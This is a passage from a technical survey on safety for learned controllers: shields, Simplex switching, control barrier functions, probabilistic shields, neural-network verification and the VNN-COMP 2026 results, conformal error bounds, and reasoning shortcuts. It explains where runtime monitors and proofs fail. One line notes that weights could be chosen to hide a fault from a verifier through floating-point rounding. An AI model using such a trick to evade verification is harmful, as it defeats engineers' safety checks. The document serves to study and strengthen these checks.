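The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the level could therefore reach 100 litres, and the specification requires it to stay below 100.

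Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system never breaks the specification and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if, in some plant consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the controller did afterwards.

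Both proofs depend on the abstraction. If the plant behaves in a way the abstraction doesn't allow, the controller wins the game by definition, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. For example, if the water pressure rises and the inflow reaches 3 litres per second, opening the valve when the tank holds 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood it.

The shield also has to stay in place after training. In one version of the method, when the learned controller proposes an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a safe one and the training algorithm credits the resulting reward to the unsafe proposal. The controller may then keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, and without the shield it would carry them out.

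### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex design switches between two complete controllers instead of correcting single actions. An unverified controller runs the plant for performance, a simple verified controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as an architecture for process-control systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues use it as the layer that protects a neuro-symbolic system during operation.

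The guarantee depends on a set of recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as permitted states from which the verified controller keeps the plant in the same set for ever. If the plant starts in this set and the decision module always switches before the plant leaves it, the plant never enters a forbidden state. The paper also describes a common way to switch in time, which is to shrink the set by the furthest the plant can move in one step. In the reactor variant with unreacted material, the verified controller shuts the feed and the recoverable set ends at 144 °C. With a maximum feed of 9, the temperature can rise by 5 °C per step, so a decision module that uses only the current temperature must switch as soon as the temperature exceeds 139 °C.

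Real plants have many variables, and finding the recoverable set is most of the work. One method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls continually while the verified controller is running. A common choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the plant's deviation from its target state and P is a matrix. Since V cannot rise, a plant that starts in the region V ≤ c, which is an ellipsoid, stays there. If the true recoverable set has a different shape, the ellipsoid misses part of it.

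The decision module can instead simulate the verified controller from the current state and check that the plant reaches a small set that engineers have already proved invariant. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method suits complex plants and changing surroundings, but that longer simulations make the prediction more sensitive to noise. A simulation also tests only certain points in time, so it can miss a brief violation between them.

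The small invariant set has to suit the equipment. A road vehicle can stop and stay where it is, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep circling. The reactor is more like the aircraft, because it stays safe only while the cooling runs.

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the second controller. In their design, that controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the learned controller's next command and ends with a command the plant can repeat indefinitely. For the reactor, the sequence could be "feed at the proposed rate for one step, then keep the feed shut and the cooling on". The decision module checks the whole sequence and stores it if it is safe. If a later check fails or takes too long, the plant carries out the rest of the stored sequence.

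The safety proof is again by induction. The decision module starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one, so a safe sequence is always available, however badly both controllers perform. The proof assumes that the initial sequence is safe, the decision module is correct and the model of the plant is accurate.

The plant model can be the weakest of these. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design on a robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, but the real robot strayed by as much as 11 metres. Only a 15-step prediction kept it within the limit in every configuration. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay.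 Jäger and colleagues found the 15-step horizon by experiment, so the proof does not cover that choice.

Faults in the computer can also break the guarantee. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system is safe only if the verified controller and the decision module execute correctly. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain why neural networks make correct execution harder to ensure. The software and graphics processors that run them are designed for good average speed, so the delay before each output varies widely. They also depend on large amounts of code not written to safety standards.

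Nesti and colleagues therefore run the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated virtual machines on the same chip. If the network misses a deadline, the monitor can switch to the safe controller. The calculation must still include the remaining delay. For example, if the reactor's valve responds one step late, the previous feed of 9 continues for that step and heats the mixture from 147 °C to 152 °C, even though the shield's command of 7 was correct.

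### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses the invariant set as one inequality that a filter can check continuously. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the simple reactor, h = 150 − T. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that the set is invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point on the boundary, provided the gradient of h is not zero there.

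Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, extend the condition to the whole set:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h can fall quickly, but the limit on how fast it can fall tightens as the plant gets closer, and at the boundary it cannot fall at all. The theorem is that if every state has an available action that satisfies the inequality, any controller that always chooses such an action keeps the plant in the set, as long as its actions do not change too abruptly with the state. If a disturbance pushes the plant slightly out of the set, satisfying the same inequality brings it back.

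*Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a version for plants that move in steps:

next h ≥ (1 − η) · h, with η between 0 and 1

If h is not negative now, it cannot be negative at the next step. At 147 °C, the reactor has h = 3. With η = 1, the next h must be at least 0, so the feed may be up to 7, as with the shield. With η = 0.5, the next h must be at least 1.5, which limits the feed to 5.5 and the next temperature to 148.5 °C. With η = 0, the mixture may not get warmer, so the feed may be at most 4. A smaller η makes the plant approach its limit more gradually but also slows the batch.

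When the learned controller proposes an action that violates the inequality, the filter replaces that action with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly and has no limits of its own, the projection formula for a single linear rule gives the replacement, and the rule's coefficients depend on the plant's state.

But the theorem requires an action that the plant can carry out, and actuators have limits. If a damaged valve always lets through a feed of at least 5, the mixture warms by at least 1 °C per step whatever the filter's output, and no barrier function can prevent it from overheating.

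Actions that take effect only after a delay cause a different difficulty. In the reactor variant, new feed first adds to the unreacted material and heats the mixture later, so the present rate of heating may not depend on the present feed at all. The filter then cannot use the inequality to choose a feed. Ames and colleagues describe one solution, which is to include higher derivatives of h so that the filter also limits how fast the rate of heating changes.

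Their other solution uses a fallback manoeuvre. For each state, engineers calculate how close the plant would come to its limit if the fallback started immediately, and they use this smallest distance as h. In the reactor variant, the fallback is a shutdown, after which the temperature peaks at T + 6, so h = 150 − (T + 6) = 144 − T. This gives the same threshold of 144 °C.

Finding a valid h is hard for complex plants. Jäger and colleagues describe constructing barrier functions for nonlinear systems with limited actuators as an open problem. They add that the filter's optimisation may have no solution when constraints conflict, or may not finish in time.

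Accounts also differ on how smoothly these filters work. Hobbs and colleagues say the filters' corrections vary smoothly, which avoids the abrupt changes of a switching design but adds complexity and generally takes more computing power. Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly and wear out the actuators. Both can be right, because a correction that varies smoothly with the measured state will still jitter if the measurement does.

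### When the shield cannot see the whole state

The proofs above assume that the safety component has accurate information about the plant's state. In practice, it has a few imperfect readings, and some important quantities have no sensor. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and missing information carry over into the symbols a neuro-symbolic system reasons about. They recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful symbol as a fact. The specification then needs a rule for "unknown", such as shutting off the feed.

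A shield can allow for partial observation by tracking every state consistent with its readings and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them. A reading of 145 °C with an error of up to 2 °C means the mixture is between 143 °C and 147 °C. The highest feed that is safe at every temperature in this range is 7, the same as with the 2 °C margin.

Earlier readings can narrow the range of possible temperatures. If the mixture was at most 144 °C one step ago and the feed was 5, the mixture can be at most 145 °C now, and the shield can safely permit a feed of 9. But the shield then relies on the plant model to rule out temperatures that the sensor reading alone would not exclude, so an error in the model can be as dangerous as an error in the sensor.

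The shield has to use the worst possible value for any quantity that no sensor measures. If the unreacted material is not measured and could add between 0 and 6 °C, the limit is 144 °C in every batch, even those with no unreacted material. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) addresses the corresponding problem for control barrier functions.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a cooling pump can fail at any moment, this may rule out nearly everything the plant does. Probabilistic shields therefore allow a small total risk. They use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every action.

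A limit on this total is hard to enforce. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a common design, the δ-shield, does not do so. It blocks an action if its risk is too much higher than that of the safest action available at the time. Each step can pass this test while the total risk exceeds the limit. For example, if each of ten steps adds an independent risk of 2%, the total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

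Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and never interfere with a safe controller. In a version of their argument, the plant enters condition A or condition B with equal probability. In each condition, the controller can choose a fast action, which always causes an accident, or a slow one, which never does. The specification allows an accident probability of 0.5, so a controller that acts fast in only one of the conditions is within the limit, but one that acts fast in both exceeds it. When the plant is in A, the shield cannot observe what the controller would have done in B. It must therefore either permit the fast action in both conditions, which allows the third controller to exceed the limit, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a controller that was within the limit.

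The shield therefore has to make an assumption about the situations that did not occur. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, shields that assumed the worst permitted the same actions as classical ones, while shields that assumed the best blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave weaker guarantees. Heck and colleagues also build shields that start cautiously and permit more as they process records of what the controller does, without exceeding the risk limit, though this can require many records.

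All these calculations use known probabilities, which are rarely available for a new plant. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The software estimates a range for each probability from experience and recalculates the shield as the ranges narrow. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and permits it.

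The robust shield may block so many actions that the controller never collects the data that would show some of them to be safe. The optimistic shield lets the controller try these actions and collect the data, at the risk that some are unsafe. That risk may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a full reactor.

Some of their ranges come from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(40)/(2ε²) observations to estimate a single probability to within ε with 95% confidence. That is 185 observations for an accuracy of 0.1, but about 1.8 million for 0.001. Serious hazards have to be much rarer than one in a thousand, so operators cannot estimate their probabilities this way from a plant's operating data.

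### The price of caution

Each allowance for information the safety component lacks reduces the range in which the learned controller can work. In the reactor variant, a decision module that uses only the current temperature needs margins of 6 °C for unreacted material, 5 °C for the rise during one step and 2 °C for sensor error. It therefore switches above 150 − 6 − 5 − 2 = 137 °C. If the firm installed the learned controller to run the reactor close to 150 °C, it may lose most of the benefit.

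The safety theorems alone do not prevent unnecessary interventions. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module that rejects every new command sequence is correct by their definition. They therefore also prove a transparency theorem, under which the learned controller keeps full control if three conditions hold. All its commands must leave a safe way out, the second controller must always find such a way out when one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe sequence. Real components rarely meet the last two conditions exactly, and each shortfall leads to unnecessary interventions. Marra and colleagues similarly note that overly restrictive constraints can worsen the performance of neuro-symbolic systems in general.

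Better information can recover some of the loss. Jäger and colleagues divide the possible bends in the robot's path into ranges and calculate a recoverable set for each range in advance. During operation, the robot has to stay only in the sets for the bends it could meet while recovering, which leaves it more room than a single set that covers every possible bend. The reactor's shield could use the temperature of the cooling water in the same way. If the jacket removes 4 °C per step in summer and 6 °C in winter, a shield that has to be valid all year permits a feed of 7 at 147 °C, but one that takes the water temperature into account can permit 9 in winter. Its guarantee then also depends on that temperature being measured correctly.

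Handing control back too early can also make the plant switch repeatedly between controllers. If the verified controller takes over above 139 °C and returns control at 138 °C, the plant may switch back and forth every few minutes. Designers usually wait until the plant is well inside the safe set before returning control, which prevents this but keeps the learned controller inactive for longer.

People may also switch off a system that intervenes too often. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements for Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls fighter aircraft out of a dive towards the ground. In order of priority, it had to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The developers asked test pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they classed a recovery as a nuisance if it started 1.5 seconds or more before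 the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

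## Machine verification of particular networks

Verification examines one trained network, unlike the proofs about output layers and shields, which hold for any network. A program called a verifier reads the network's weights and tries to prove an input–output property, which states that for every input in a given region, the output stays within a permitted set. Testing cannot prove this because the region contains far too many inputs to try. The verifier either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the region whose output is forbidden), or runs out of time. A proof covers only the exact weights examined, so engineers have to repeat the verification each time they retrain the network.

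### A proof by hand

Most networks in this field use ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a network with a single ReLU unit adjusts the reactor's feed rate, in litres per minute. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are two sensor readings on a scale from −1 to 1, and it computes

z = x₁ + x₂, h = max(0, z), y = h + x₁ − x₂

The property is that the adjustment y never exceeds 2.5.

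The quickest method, interval bounds, calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Here z lies between −2 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because the method bounds h and x₁ − x₂ separately even though both depend on x₂. They cannot both reach 2 at once, since h reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and x₁ − x₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ is −1.

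Linear relaxation keeps the connection by enclosing the bent ReLU graph between straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph never rises above the line that joins its two ends:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives h ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting it into the formula for y gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, which is at most 3. The bound is better, but it still exceeds 2.5.

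The verifier then branches, treating the two sides of the bend as separate cases. If z is at least 0, then h = z and y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If z is at most 0, then h = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the limit were 1.5, the verifier could report the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y = 2.

Each additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these cases because a unit whose z cannot change sign within the region needs no branching, and good linear bounds often settle a branch long before every unit has been split. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the leading tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor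 and tightens them by adjusting the slopes of the lines. For smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer solver, which represents each unit's side of the bend with a variable that must be 0 or 1. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, records why a combination of choices cannot contain a counterexample, then skips other branches to which the same reason applies.

No known method is fast on every network. One of the competition's benchmarks translates each logical formula into a ReLU network so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

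### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field's founding case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the two aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks together with their verifier, Reluplex. One property is that the advisory "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

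The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Engineers can now run the same kind of check in commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* documents an interface available since release R2026a.

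Across the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advisory suits the encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Learned safe sets for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Set obeys the constraints and is invariant | 12 of 12 |
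| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate is stable, monotonic or in an expected range | 62 of 62 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of grid limits stay within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same | 160 of 200 |
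| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 123 of 200 |

The learned safe sets are the networks closest to the control barrier functions of the previous section. The verifier checks invariance over the entire bounded state space, and it refuted invariance for 6 of the 12, so a network trained to represent a safe set may well not represent one.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some VGG-16 instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units uncertain. The vision transformers are less than a thousandth of VGG-16's size, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

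Results from a simple baseline tool, SuperSimple, show that proving a property is harder than finding a counterexample. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

An industrial network would not necessarily have a 94% chance of success. The participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and the designers of several benchmarks simplified the networks to suit the tools. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. Chiatti and colleagues similarly note that verification guarantees in general often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

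Training a network to make proofs easier can reduce its accuracy. In one benchmark, a network trained to tolerate pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% would keep the correct label under any such change. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

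### When a proof is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check because it may consist of a huge number of cases that the verifier has ruled out, and verifiers have bugs. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such results and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

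These counts may miss some errors, because for most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the scoring probably would not have revealed any errors in them. Two other benchmarks test for such faults directly, one with problems whose answers are known and one with counterexamples planted where ordinary searches rarely find them. The winner made its only error on the benchmark with planted counterexamples.

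A better safeguard is to have the verifier write its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. For the feed controller, the proof would list the two cases and the inequality that settles each. The checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, which it can do exactly with fractions. A bug in the verifier could then stop it from finding a proof, but the checker would reject a false one. Ladner and colleagues report growing research on such proofs and name requiring them in the competition as a long-term goal.

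A correct proof about a network may not hold on the plant's computer, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round the result of each step. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A network that adds 16,777,216 to an input of 1 and then subtracts it again therefore outputs 0 instead of 1. A computer that does the subtraction first gets 1, so the same network can behave differently on two machines. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, but someone who wanted to hide a fault from a verifier could choose them.

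In ordinary networks, rounding matters mainly when an output is very close to its limit. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for this reason. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses a forbidden value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the counterexample cannot count against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

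Engineers can avoid borderline cases by proving a stricter limit. If they can show that rounding changes the feed adjustment by at most 0.01, a proof over real numbers that it never exceeds 2.49 guarantees that it stays within 2.5 on the machine. The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. PyRAT's developers say their tool, which came third, accounts for this rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

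### Pixels and hazards

A correct proof is useful for safety only if its property concerns the hazard. For camera networks, most properties concern pixels instead. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the input region contains the images a camera could record if it moved by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. The winner settled 99 of the 100 instances, but a moving robot travels much further than such distances between images. The proofs also do not cover fog, glare or a dirty lens, which can change most of an image by large amounts.

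One solution is to describe the input region in physical terms. Engineers train a generator, a second network that turns a position and a few numbers describing the surroundings into a camera image. They then connect it to the network they want to verify, so the combined network takes these values as input. The competition includes a controller for a taxiing aircraft built this way. It has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 of its instances. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated region, but a real camera may record images that the generator cannot produce.

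The reactor's temperature estimator does not use images, but its most important property still cannot be verified from the network alone. The shield's 2 °C margin relies on a bound on the gap between the estimated and true temperatures, and the true temperature is not an input to the network. Stating this bound in a form that a verifier can check requires a model of how temperature affects the pressures and flows that the network receives. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

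### A contract for the camera network

Several studies have tried to make this connection for TaxiNet, the camera network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The 24-layer network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft has to stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

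Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the camera and network out of the proof. They model the controller and the aircraft's motion with a finite number of states, using three ranges of position and three of heading in the simplest version. They first check that the system is safe if all the network's estimates are correct. Software then computes a contract, the weakest condition on the estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. Like the software that computes a shield, it works backwards from the unsafe states and forbids any estimate that could lead to one. They prove that the whole system is safe exactly when the camera and network together satisfy this contract.

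The contract permits errors that do not change which way the controller turns. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. A correct estimate makes the controller turn left. The contract also permits an estimate whose only error is to report the heading as straight or the position as central, because the controller still turns left. It forbids the other six combinations of position and heading.

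Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the contract, because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They instead use a version of the contract as a runtime monitor, which stops the system when the estimates violate it. Since the monitor cannot observe the aircraft's true position, it can allow only sequences of estimates that are safe whatever the true positions are. This makes it so strict that the probability of it stopping the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although the probability rises more slowly for a more accurate network.

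Like a shield's guarantee, the proof depends on the model of the plant, here the aircraft. In that model, an aircraft that points straight ahead and is commanded to go straight never drifts, but a real one might drift in a crosswind.

### A probabilistic model of its errors

The same group also replaced the camera and network with measured error rates. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. When the aircraft pointed right, the network's estimate was "right" in 51.6% of images, "straight" in 37.7% and "left" in 10.7%. They put these rates into a model of the whole system, then used a probabilistic model checker to compute the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth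 of a second.

The model checker's calculation is exact, but the error rates it uses are statistical estimates. The result holds only if the images represent operating conditions and those conditions stay the same. The model also draws each error independently of the previous ones, which makes the chance of three "left" estimates in a row while the aircraft points right 0.107³, or about 1 in 800. But if low sun causes the error, the network may repeat it for as long as the sun is in view, and the chance of three in a row could be nearly as high as the chance of one. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs dramatically differently in bright and dark conditions, so one set of error rates cannot describe both.

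The model can also underestimate the probability of rare errors. None of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left produced the estimate "right", so the model gives this error a probability of zero. The data show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but they could not complete the calculation for more than four steps within two hours, and it ignored errors that had not occurred in the data.

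*SAVER* (2024) uses sampling instead of a model of the errors. It tests whether an aircraft that starts 5 metres from the centre line has at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of it after 100 metres. With random noise added to the images, the system failed. The method needed 381 samples to estimate the probabilities to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence. As with Hoeffding's inequality, estimating them to within 0.001 would take millions.

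### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a bound that a proof can use. Engineers run the estimator on n calibration examples with known true values and sort its errors by size. To cover the next error with probability 1 − δ, they take the k-th smallest error as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For 99 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the next example comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds for any network and any shape of error distribution.

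If the resulting bound for the reactor's temperature estimator is 2 °C, the shield can use that bound as its margin. The proof then shows that the mixture stays within 150 °C as long as the estimator's errors stay within 2 °C. The proof is certain, but it relies on a statistical bound, which the error may exceed in up to one reading in 20.

To limit the total risk over a batch of 100 readings to 5%, engineers could allow each reading a risk of 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration examples. They could instead record the largest error in each of 19 complete batches and use the largest of those 19. This covers every reading in the next batch with 95% probability, even if errors persist from one reading to the next. But reducing the risk to 0.1% per batch would take 999 calibration batches, or nearly three years at one batch a day.

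A single bound also has to cover the conditions in which the estimator performs worst, so it can make the shield more restrictive than necessary in other conditions. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound vary with the system's state, and obtains tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods for a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a search algorithm to divide the states into regions that give the tightest bounds. It then combines these bounds with reachability analysis, which calculates every state the system could reach if the errors stay within them. Its results were also less conservative than those of earlier methods in two case studies.

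*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a taxiing network that classifies images into 15 combinations of position and heading. Because the network is a classifier, the method produces a set of possible states instead of an error margin. A shield can then permit only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

Installing the shield can invalidate the bound. Suppose the calibration batches come from a plant whose operators kept the mixture below 130 °C, and the firm then uses the new shield to run at 145 °C. The calibration data include no batches at that temperature, so the estimator's 95% guarantee no longer applies.

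## Experiments on whether the symbols mean what they should

Conformal prediction can bound a symbol's error only if engineers know the symbol's true value in the calibration examples. Many neuro-symbolic systems lack these values even for training. Their training data contain only final outcomes, so the training algorithm must infer the symbols' meanings from these outcomes and the rules. The rules often allow more than one interpretation of the symbols, so a model can get every outcome right with symbols that have the wrong meaning. This is called a reasoning shortcut, and the usual accuracy figures do not reveal it.

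### A valve and a pump

Suppose a pump moves liquid from a tank through a line with a valve. A network takes vibration and pressure signals as input and outputs two symbols, "valve closed" and "pump off". A rule then predicts no flow if the valve is closed or the pump is off, and flow otherwise. The training labels record only whether liquid flowed, because a flow meter supplies that label automatically and nobody recorded the valve's position.

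A network that swaps the two symbols still predicts the flow correctly in every state:

| True state | State the model reports | Predicted flow | Actual flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open, pump running | Valve open, pump running | Yes | Yes |
| Valve closed, pump running | Valve open, pump off | No | No |
| Valve open, pump off | Valve closed, pump running | No | No |
| Valve closed, pump off | Valve closed, pump off | No | No |

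The firm later adds a maintenance rule that permits technicians to open the line when "valve closed" is true. One day the pump is off and the valve is open. The model outputs "valve closed", and the system permits the technicians to open a line still connected to a full tank. The system has followed both rules, and a constraint layer would not have helped, because it does not check whether the symbols are true.

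Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a driving example with the same structure in their survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so its model can confuse the two and still choose the right action. If the same model is used in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive at pedestrians. They add that shortcuts undermine verification. A proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" is of little use if the symbol means something else.

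### Counting shortcuts

Let g be the true state, α(g) the state the model reports when the true state is g, and β(g) the conclusion that the rules draw from a state. A correctly grounded model has α(g) = g everywhere. A reasoning shortcut is any other mapping α that satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every state g in the training data.

A model that has learned a shortcut fits the labels as well as a correct one does. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that fit the labels this well, minus 1 for the correct mapping. This count assumes that the input signals determine the true state and that the rules give exactly one conclusion for each state.

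In the valve example, only one state produces flow, so the model must report that state correctly. It can report each of the three no-flow states as any no-flow state. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In 18 of these, the model reports a closed valve when the valve is open and the pump is off, which is the dangerous error under the maintenance rule.

More generally, M states that lead to the same conclusion multiply the count by Mᴹ. If a blocked filter could also stop the flow, there would be seven no-flow states and 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce these counts, which already assume that every state occurs in training. Gaps in the data increase them. If operators always stop the pump before they close the valve, the training data never include a closed valve with a running pump. The model may then report that combination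 as any state, and the count for the valve and pump rises from 26 to 35.

According to the survey, if the count of shortcuts of this kind is zero, a model that fits the labels perfectly must have the right symbols, at least with rule layers based on probability. This result assumes unlimited data.

### Symmetries in the rules

Because "or" is symmetric, swapping the valve and the pump does not change the conclusion. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies such symmetries by listing the possible meanings of a network's outputs and checking which assignments satisfy all the rules. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, with each digit used once. The rules require only that the first and last outputs add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, and the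 seven unintended ones are shortcuts.

One possible check is to swap each pair of symbols and see whether a rule breaks. Takemura and colleagues prove that every swap breaks a rule if the set of rules has no shortcuts and each symbol has a different meaning. But every swap can also break a rule in a set that has shortcuts. For example, suppose a rotary valve always turns from position 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, and the rules specify only this order. Swapping any two positions breaks the order, but a model that reports every position as the next one satisfies the rules even though all its reports are wrong.

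Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One alternative mapping is enough to show that the rules allow a shortcut, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no alternative exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as the counting problem behind exact probabilistic layers.

### Label accuracy and concept accuracy

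Experiments on shortcuts need data for which researchers know the true symbols but can withhold them from training. The researchers then measure the accuracy of the final outcomes (label accuracy) separately from the accuracy of the symbols (concept accuracy). Many experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network receives images of two digits, the label is their sum, and the symbols are the digits.

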